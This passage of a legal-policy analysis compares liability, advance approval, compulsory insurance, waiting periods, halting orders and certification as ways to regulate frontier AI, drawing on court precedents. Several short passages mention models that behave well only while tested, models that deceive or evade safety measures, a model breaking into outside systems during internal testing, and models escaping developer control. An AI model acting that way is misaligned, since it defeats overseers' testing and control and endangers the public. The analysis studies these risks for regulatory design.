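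Congress might avoid these limits with a civil penalty payable to the government, but the penalty would have to be far larger than those legislatures have set so far. California's 2025 frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff.

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that the scheme fails for disasters that come without warning. He also concedes that foreign developers with few assets in the country where people are hurt may escape judgment, and that some contributions to risk are too indirect for any lawsuit. For example, a lab that publishes its methods may help rivals catch up and push the leaders into taking less care, but nobody could realistically sue it for that.

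### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because of insolvency. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other has the same chance of causing $5 trillion but earns more. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury may then find that it took reasonable care and owes nothing.

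Ramakrishnan's second example includes the cost of safety. A developer worth $5 billion has a model that could do $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programs. The last column of the table, calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures, adds each program's cost to the damages a company with $5 billion would expect to pay if courts held it liable.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected damages |
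|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 percent | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic program because it is cheapest overall. Under negligence, it picks the advanced program if a jury would accept that as reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million and owes no damages. If only the comprehensive program counts as reasonable care, the developer returns to the basic program, because being negligent has an expected cost of $60 million and avoiding liability would cost $200 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. The comprehensive program is still the best for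 society, since the extra $150 million it costs over the advanced one prevents $800 million in expected harm.

Negligence liability therefore reduces the insolvency problem but doesn't solve it. It doesn't help in the illustrative calculation, where the only adequate precaution costs $4 billion and a negligent developer expects to pay $1 billion. Fear of bad publicity might make up some of the difference, especially since negligence trials tend to reveal how a company made its decisions.

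Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that negligence can't cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathize with an AI company that argued nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did, and found no case in which a developer had tried that defense. He would make such suits easier by letting a jury infer negligence from the model's conduct alone if that conduct would be a serious crime for a person. He also values negligence because it lets a court consider a model's benefits to other people, such as helping them defend against cyberattacks.

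Despite this defense, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. A government lawyer would quote this change of mind. But a developer could reply that Ramakrishnan wants independent experts to check that companies investigate and reduce their risks, which can be done without banning release until the government approves.

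Slow courts weaken both kinds of liability. A tort case can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If a company discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, an eight-year wait reduces an expected $1 billion payment to about $470 million in today's terms, unless the court adds interest. Weil answers that companies respond to the damages they expect, so a clear statute can influence them long before anyone wins a case. That is a good answer to uncertainty about the law, but companies would still discount damages they expect to pay years later.

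Delay also creates a new danger. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a huge disaster and is waiting for the judgment that will ruin it. Because the developer has little left to lose, it may rush out an even riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### What approval would miss

These weaknesses in liability help the government's case only if approval works better, and approval also has serious weaknesses. Tests show what a model did for a particular group of testers in a limited time. After release, attackers may have months to find a prompt or extra software that gets the model to do things the testers did not see. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

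Good testers may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that the leading independent testing groups depend on AI companies for access to models and employ many of those companies' former staff, some of whom probably still own shares in them. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are skeptical of liability, admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards work. Weil goes further and doubts that any rule short of a ban on the most capable models could ensure safety, because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliable.

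Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, which may fall well short of the damage from a bad accident. The government also licenses every reactor, and its lawyers could cite nuclear power as a precedent for not relying on liability alone when no company could pay for the worst case. Weil replies that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so the licensing agency knows what to demand.

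Some models may behave well only while someone is testing them. Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States that did something similar. Their software turned the pollution controls up when it recognized an emissions test, and the Environmental Protection Agency certified the cars for sale. Approval failed to catch the deception, and the company paid more than $20 billion in US fines and settlements only after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the deceptive software, but an AI model might learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. Kierans and colleagues warn that training may give models the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures.

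A review just before release also comes too late for some dangers. Kierans and colleagues say developers may use their best models internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. The OpenAI model that broke into other organizations' systems did so during an internal test. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before the developer applies for approval. The sample approval statute would prevent none of this because it regulates only release, while the sample liability statute would apply to a disaster caused by an unreleased model.

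In the illustrative calculation, if half the risk arises before release, a review that catches 60 percent of the rest catches 30 percent of the total, well above the 15 percent needed to justify the delay. But if the tests catch only a quarter of the later risk, the total falls to 12.5 percent, which is too little to justify it. A law could address some of the risk before release by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, as the SAFE AI Act draft does. Such a rule might raise fewer free speech problems than a rule about release, since a model running inside a laboratory isn't yet communicating with the public.

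One clear advantage of approval is that it stops a developer from releasing a model before the tests are finished. Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week to launch before Google. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI has answered that its testing was thorough. If the allegation is true, the prospect of liability didn't stop OpenAI from rushing its tests.

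### How much courts trust predictions

Neither side can prove what would happen under the other's law, so the outcome may depend on who bears the risk of uncertainty. When a law is content-neutral, the Supreme Court defers considerably to Congress's predictions. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and fail. In 1994, the Court sent the case back for more evidence. In 1997, after another 18 months of fact-finding, it upheld the law 5–4 under intermediate scrutiny. The majority asked whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and based on substantial evidence, not whether it was right.

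The Court applied the same approach to national security in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The government worried that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users. TikTok argued that this was unlikely and proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. Under intermediate scrutiny, the Court accepted the government's prediction as reasonable even if China had not yet used its power in this way. It also held that the government had latitude to choose a stronger remedy.

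*TikTok* is probably the government's best precedent, because the government won even though the harm lay in the future and a less restrictive alternative was available. A developer would emphasize that a foreign adversary controlled TikTok's owner, that officials had spent years negotiating with the company over alternatives, and that the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. *McCullen*, the abortion clinic case, also shows that courts' deference to the government has limits under intermediate scrutiny.

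*Holder* is more useful if a court finds the approval rule content-based. The Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, yet held that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it tries to prevent imminent harm to national security. It relied on findings by Congress and a State Department official's affidavit that even peaceful help can free up a terrorist group's resources for violence. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that the government had not shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would have that effect. A court that followed *Holder* might accept expert evidence that a model speeds up work on biological weapons, without requiring proof that someone had used it to build one.

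But the Court took nearly the opposite approach in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Citing *Turner*, California argued that it could rely on a prediction that the games would harm children. Justice Scalia replied that *Turner* had involved only intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the state bore the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The state's studies showed only a correlation between violent games and small effects on children, and one of its own experts had found similar effects from cartoons.

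If courts applied *Brown* literally to AI, the government might be unable to act against any catastrophe that had not already happened. A judge could reasonably distinguish AI from the violent video games in that case. California could study millions of children who had played those games, and the studies failed to show that the games caused harm. The government can't run such a study on AI-assisted pandemics, but it can test whether a model gives a novice substantially more help than public sources do. It can also use a developer's accounts to prove that the company could not pay for the harm. The accounts are the government's strongest evidence because they require hardly any prediction.

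Under *Turner*, a court might defer to Congress's general judgment that liability deters catastrophes poorly. An agency, however, would predict whether a particular model is dangerous, and under the redrafted approval statute a judge would decide that question afresh. The government could therefore lose a case about a particular model even if the court accepted Congress's judgment about liability.

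### The evidence each side would need

If the approval rule is content-neutral, the government may need only a careful congressional record. Under strict scrutiny, it would need evidence strong enough to hold up at trial.

| Question | Evidence for the government | Evidence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Could developers pay? | Accounts showing that payable assets fall far short of plausible losses | Guarantees from a parent company, or reserves large enough to close the gap |
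| Does liability change their behavior? | Internal documents showing that a company rejected a safeguard because damages would cost it less | Records showing that companies added effective safeguards because of lawsuits or legal advice |
| Would victims win? | Attacks that investigators could not trace to a model, and dismissed suits over criminal misuse | Successful tracing of past attacks, and verdicts against developers |
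| Would near misses come first? | Disasters in other industries that arrived without earlier lawsuits | A record of small AI accidents with the same causes as the feared large ones |
| Does review catch dangers? | Trials in which testers find flaws that someone has deliberately hidden in a model | Models that passed official tests and then proved dangerous |
| When does the danger arise? | Evidence that most of the risk begins when outsiders get access | Serious incidents during internal use, or thefts of unreleased weights |

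Congress could obtain some of this evidence before passing an approval law. It could pay one team to train hidden dangers into some models and another to look for them within 45 days, without telling the second team which models had been altered. The government would have evidence that review works if the second team found most of the dangers. If it found only one in ten, a developer would have a good argument that the law restricts speech without preventing much harm.

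## Insurance, waiting periods and halting orders as intermediate options

A developer that challenges the sample approval statute can propose, besides liability, any measure that restricts speech less and works about as well, even one that no legislature has passed. It can also propose several measures together. Four options are compulsory insurance, a fixed waiting period, orders that halt a model already in use, and optional safety certification in return for protection from lawsuits. Insurance and waiting periods restrain release in advance, so they could face some of the same objections as approval.

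### Insurance as a condition of release

If a law required insurance, a developer could not release a model without proof of coverage, such as $1 billion for physical injury and property damage. An insurer, not an agency, would decide whether to cover the model, at what price and on what conditions. Requiring insurance could reduce two weaknesses of liability. Victims could collect up to the insured amount even if the developer went bankrupt, and a developer with poor safeguards might pay a higher premium before release instead of facing a judgment years later.

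But if releasing a model is speech, such a law forbids speech until the speaker buys a policy. The closest precedents concern demonstrations. In 1977, a neo-Nazi group planned to march in Skokie, Illinois, where more than half of the residents were Jewish and up to several thousand had survived the Holocaust. The village responded by requiring a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people. To get one, applicants needed $300,000 in liability insurance and $50,000 in property damage insurance.

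In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois struck down the village's insurance requirement as a "virtually insuperable obstacle" to free speech. A broker had approached 13 insurers and brokerages for the group, including specialists in unusual risks, and all of them turned her down. She testified that insurers wrote such policies only as a favor to well-established organizations, and that the premium could have been as much as $1,000 per event. The village had no evidence that it needed the insurance, and it could exempt groups it approved of, such as the American Legion, by co-sponsoring their events.

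The Seventh Circuit's *Collin v. Smith* (1978) affirmed the result on narrower grounds. The village had conceded that it could not apply the insurance rule to these marchers, so the court did not decide whether every such rule is invalid, which it considered "a close question". The majority observed that the groups whose marches made the village most want insurance would usually be unable to get it. It added that the village could protect itself more narrowly by punishing whoever hurt people or damaged property. Judge Sprecher, who dissented on this point, agreed that the insurance rule was a prior restraint but would have upheld it as a neutral regulation of how people demonstrate.

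The same mismatch could arise with AI, though there it might be partly deliberate. If insurers examined each model and refused coverage only to the most dangerous ones, the law would hold back the models that worry the government most. But the insurers in the Skokie case had not examined the march, and avoided such policies because the risks were unknown. If insurers avoided all frontier models for the same reason, they would keep harmless models off the market too.

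The price of an insurance policy can also raise a free speech problem. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered permit fees in a Georgia county where policing a civil rights march had cost more than $670,000. The county let an administrator set a fee of up to $1,000, depending partly on the expected cost of keeping order. He charged $100 to a group that wanted to protest against the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday, but had charged $25 for a bike race and $5 for a Girl Scouts activity.

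The Court struck down the fee rule 5–4 because the administrator had no standards to follow and because a charge for protecting speakers from hostile crowds depends on what the speakers say. The size of the fee was irrelevant, so a lower maximum would not have saved the rule.

An AI insurer would also charge according to content if it expected more lawsuits against a model that speaks frankly about medicine or politics. It is unclear whether *Forsyth* applies, because a private company would set the price but the government would force the developer to pay it. A drafter could reduce the problem by requiring coverage only for large physical disasters, which are the harms that trigger strict liability under the sample liability statute.

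The most detailed analysis is in the Tenth Circuit's *iMatter Utah v. Njord* (2014). A climate group wanted to march down a state highway in Salt Lake City, but Utah required insurance of $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total. The appeals court put the premium at $300 to $500, though the group had estimated about $2,500, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *iMatter Utah et al v. Njord et al* (2013). The group said it could not afford a policy, Utah refused to waive the requirement, and the marchers had to use the sidewalk.

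The Tenth Circuit treated the rule as content-neutral but still struck it down. Utah had no evidence that it needed so much coverage, and it required the same amount regardless of the march's size, length or location. The policy also arguably had to cover the acts of bystanders and state employees, for which the organizers could not be liable. For that last point, the court relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), where the Supreme Court held that an organization exercising its free speech rights is not liable for other people's unlawful acts unless it authorized or ratified them.

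An AI law could tie the amount of insurance coverage to each model's measured capabilities, which would answer the objection to a flat amount. The objection about other people's acts is harder to answer, because many of the feared disasters involve a criminal using the model. A developer would argue under *Claiborne* that it did not authorize the attack, so the government can't make it pay for the attack or insure against it. The government could reply that *Claiborne* protected the organizers of a civil rights boycott, which is different from selling access to a hacking tool.

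Utah also had no evidence that insurance made accidents less likely. A government that defended compulsory AI insurance as a safety measure would need to show that insurers inspect models competently and that developers respond to what the insurers find.

The court rejected the group's argument that Utah had to exempt people who could not afford a policy. Appeals courts disagree on whether such an exemption is required, and this one reasoned that the marchers could still use the sidewalk. A developer without insurance would have no such alternative, because it could not release its model at all.

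### The nuclear industry's layers of cover

Through the Price-Anderson Act, Congress arranged insurance for nuclear accidents that no single company could pay for. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. The operator of each nuclear plant buys $500 million in private insurance for the site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

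After a $3 billion accident, the site's policy would pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $2.5 billion would come from contributions of about $26 million per reactor. Together, the policy and the contributions can provide up to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge. The law limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the maximum of $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

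Premiums for the first layer are low, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs. No accident has yet required money from the second layer.

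The scheme's weakness is that the industry owes nothing beyond the limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Critics call the limit a subsidy, while supporters answer that the scheme gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

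Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar limit on liability could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. But limits weaken deterrence. Suppose ten developers each buy $500 million in insurance and promise to contribute $5 billion more after any disaster. If one of them caused a disaster, its insurance and the ten contributions would total $50.5 billion. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a developer had a 0.5 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm and could pay $200 billion. The new fund would cover about 2.5 percent of that harm. If the law also limited the developer's own liability to its $5 billion contribution, its expected payment would fall from $1 billion to $25 million. A drafter who wanted deterrence would therefore adopt the insurance and shared contributions without limiting liability.

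### When nobody will sell the policy

Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI. Some began selling policies in 2025 for losses caused by chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly, but others were already moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In August 2026, Jergler (2026) reported growing interest in such exclusions in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November, they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, as Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

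Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a divided market with no clear standard, where this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a stronger market, partly because insurance could speed up the use of AI.

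Most of this reporting concerns businesses that use AI, not the few companies that build frontier models. The best evidence about developers comes from Anthropic's filing to go public. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Its insurance had also failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is far smaller than the losses from the disasters that approval rules are meant to prevent.

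A law that required $100 billion in coverage would therefore probably work as a ban. A developer could argue that an unobtainable policy amounts to a refused license, and the trial court's decision in the Skokie case supports that argument. The developer would also have less procedural protection than under a licensing agency, because *Freedman* requires a censor to decide quickly and defend a refusal in court, while an insurer may take as long as it likes and refuse for any commercial reason without explanation. The government would answer that it had not refused anyone and that a developer could approach many insurers, but this is convincing only if at least one of them sells the required coverage.

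The nuclear statute contains a partial solution. As OpenJurist reproduces it, the law ties the required first layer of coverage for large reactors to the maximum that private insurers offer. It also lets the regulator accept other proof that a company can pay, such as self-insurance or another company's promise to cover the loss. An AI law with the same terms would never require a policy that nobody sells. But it would also require very little while insurers offer little or no coverage, so it would not ensure that developers could pay for a catastrophe. A drafter can't easily avoid both problems without a public fund or a government insurer.

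### A fixed waiting period

Under a notice-and-wait rule, a developer would send the government its test results and could release the model after a fixed period, say 30 days, unless a judge had forbidden it. The redraft of the sample approval statute is similar, but it lets the agency extend the ban on release by filing a lawsuit, without first getting a court order.

| | Sample approval statute | Redraft | 30-day waiting period |
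|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | No upper limit | 45 days, or up to 105 if the agency sues and 135 with an extension | 30 days, unless a judge orders more |
| If the government does nothing | No release | Release on day 45 | Release on day 30 |
| Who must go to court | The developer | The agency, by day 45 | The government, in time to win an order by day 30 |

If a model has a useful life of 18 months, a 30-day wait takes up about 5.6 percent of it and a 45-day wait about 8 percent. The greater advantage is certainty, because a developer can plan its launch for day 30 and an official who dislikes the model can't delay it by failing to act.

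Courts have rarely considered a fixed wait separately from a permit requirement. Skokie's ordinance included a 30-day application period, but the Seventh Circuit mentioned it only to show that any violence at the march would be premeditated. The court said it had decided the case quickly because delaying speech "in itself burdens" free speech rights, and by then the march was more than a year late. In *American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. City of Dearborn* (2005), the Sixth Circuit struck down a 30-day notice requirement for parades. These cases are a weaker objection to a short wait for AI, because a developer plans a release months ahead, while demonstrators often need to respond to the news within days.

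Under strict scrutiny, the government would still have to show that it uses the month-long wait for something that justifies the delay, such as testing the model. An agency backlog would not be a good reason.

A court order halting a release would itself be a prior restraint. Skokie had also persuaded a state judge to forbid the march, and the Illinois courts refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state imposing such a restraint must either provide immediate appellate review or lift the restraint during the appeal. Illinois's highest court struck down the last part of the injunction in January 1978. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's holding, a notice-and-wait law for AI would need fast appeals as well as a fast first decision.

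Evidence is the harder problem, because the government would have only 30 days to test a new model and persuade a judge, who might demand the near-certainty of harm that *Nebraska Press* requires. The government would probably succeed only if the tests revealed something dramatic, such as the model repeatedly breaking into well-defended systems. It would usually fail to block models whose dangers were slow or ambiguous.

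In US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. But if officials request more information, the wait continues until after the companies have supplied it, which can take months. An AI law that let officials extend the wait this way would be hard to distinguish from an approval rule, so only a judge should be able to extend it.

### Orders to halt a model already in use

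A law that relies on halting orders lets a company release a model without prior approval. The clearest example is the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a halt in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call reports that defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill would also require the most powerful models to have a means of shutdown, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for noncompliance.

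A shutdown mechanism restricts no speech until someone uses it. An order to use it is more vulnerable to challenge, because an order that blocks future access to a model can be a prior restraint even after the model's first release. In *Near*, the order against later issues of a newspaper was a prior restraint even though earlier issues had already been published.

*Kingsley Books* is more favorable to halting orders, because the Court allowed orders against books already on sale. But those orders concerned obscenity, which is not protected speech, and came from a judge, whereas Homeland Security would apparently issue its own. A drafter could make the bill safer by requiring a judge's approval within a few days and quick review of any appeal by the company.

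The bill's main ground for a halting order is that a model has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into computers. This helps the bill's constitutional case, because stopping a model that is not communicating with a reader looks like regulating conduct. An order to withdraw a chatbot because of what it tells people would be much harder to defend. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Under *Lakewood*, the agency would need to publish narrow definitions before anyone issued an order, at least for models whose release counts as speech.

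The maximum penalty may also be too low to deter the developer of a successful model. A developer that earned $30 million a day from a model could pay $20 million a day in penalties and still keep $10 million before costs. A judge's order would be harder to treat as a business expense, since defying one is contempt of court and can lead to jail.

Halting orders work for hosted access because the developer controls the computers that run the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 and restored access later that month. But an order can't undo what the model has already done. If the model has told a terrorist how to grow a pathogen, shutting it down only prevents it from giving further instructions.

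A halting order can do much less once a model's weights have been published, because nobody can recall them. The developer can remove the file from its own website, which would slow new downloads, but anyone who has already downloaded it could keep using it or upload it again from another country. A shutdown mechanism built into the weights would not help much either, because anyone with a copy can alter them.

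A government defending advance approval can therefore concede that halting orders are a good alternative for many hosted models and still reject them for weights. But that concession weakens the defense of a statute that treats both kinds of release alike, as the sample approval statute does. A judge might ask why Congress did not use halting orders for hosted models and reserve advance review for weights.

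### Certification in exchange for a liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system in which the government would forbid nothing in advance. A public commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to an annual audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

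A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer stopped complying. The developer would still be liable for what its models did while the developer was running them itself, such as escaping from a test and defrauding people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

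Ball defends the shield by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. A person who loses money to a telephone scam can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a developer should not have to pay for everything its customers do with a general-purpose technology. He also worries that one bad court ruling could slow the whole American industry. But phone companies do not give callers detailed instructions for committing fraud, so the comparison works better for a model that drafts a scammer's emails than for one that plans the scam.

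The plan would be hard to attack as a prior restraint, because a developer that refused certification could still release its model. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball describes existing tort law as a form of backup regulation for companies that do not take part. But if Congress also imposed strict liability that could bankrupt any uncertified developer, certification would be close to compulsory, and a developer could object to standards that controlled its model's output. The certifying bodies would be private, but a government commission would license them and could shut them down.

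The main objection is that the shield removes a reason for developers to be careful. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the threat of damages made the developer buy a $400 million safeguard. With a full shield, its expected damages from misuse would be close to zero, so it would buy the safeguard only if the certifier required it. Safety would then depend on the certifiers, who would compete for the developers' business.

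Ball anticipates a race to the most lenient certifier. If a certifier behaved negligently, the commission could revoke its license, and all its clients would lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. The threat is less credible if half the industry uses the same certifier, since the commission might hesitate to expose that many companies to lawsuits at once. Revocation would also usually come after something had gone wrong.

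One of Ball's variants would apply the full shield only to smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, a certified developer could lose the protection entirely, or a court could presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. The first option would fit the sample liability statute, which imposes strict liability from the same figure. But either option would block most suits over small cases of misuse, and Weil's plan relies on small accidents to make developers pay for near misses. The first option would also preserve liability for the large harms that developers are least able to pay for.

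Ball's proposal is therefore a weak alternative to approval if its standards are lenient. Strict standards could prevent some dangerous releases without requiring permission, but they would apply only to developers that join. Publishers of open weights may find it hardest to qualify, because they can't monitor how people use their models or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. Ball suggests that a separate private body could write standards for these publishers.

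### Ranking the designs

For a hosted model, a developer could also propose combining a 30-day waiting period, halting orders from a judge, and as much insurance as insurers will sell. The government would then have to explain why the combination would not be enough. For published weights, the waiting period would have to provide most of the protection, and the government could argue that a month is too short to find every serious danger.

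The ranking below is a judgment, since no court has compared these designs for AI. It assumes that only a judge can issue a halting order or extend a waiting period. Those two options are the hardest to rank against each other, because a halting order removes a model completely but affects few developers, while a waiting period delays all developers briefly.

| Design | Restriction (1 = least) | Reach over irreversible harm (1 = greatest) | Hosted access | Published weights |
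|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional certification with a liability shield | 1 | 4 | Can improve safeguards if standards are strict and developers join | The same, but users can remove the safeguards |
| Compulsory insurance that the market sells | 2 | 5 | Pays some victims; prevents harm only if insurers demand better safeguards | The same, though insurers may charge more because nobody can recall the weights |
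| Halting orders | 3 | 3 | Stop further use within hours, but can't undo earlier harm | Slow new downloads; existing copies stay in use |
| 30-day waiting period | 4 | 2 | Gives time for tests, repairs and a court order | The same, before anyone can copy the weights |
| Compulsory insurance that nobody sells | 5 | 1 | Prevents release | Prevents release |
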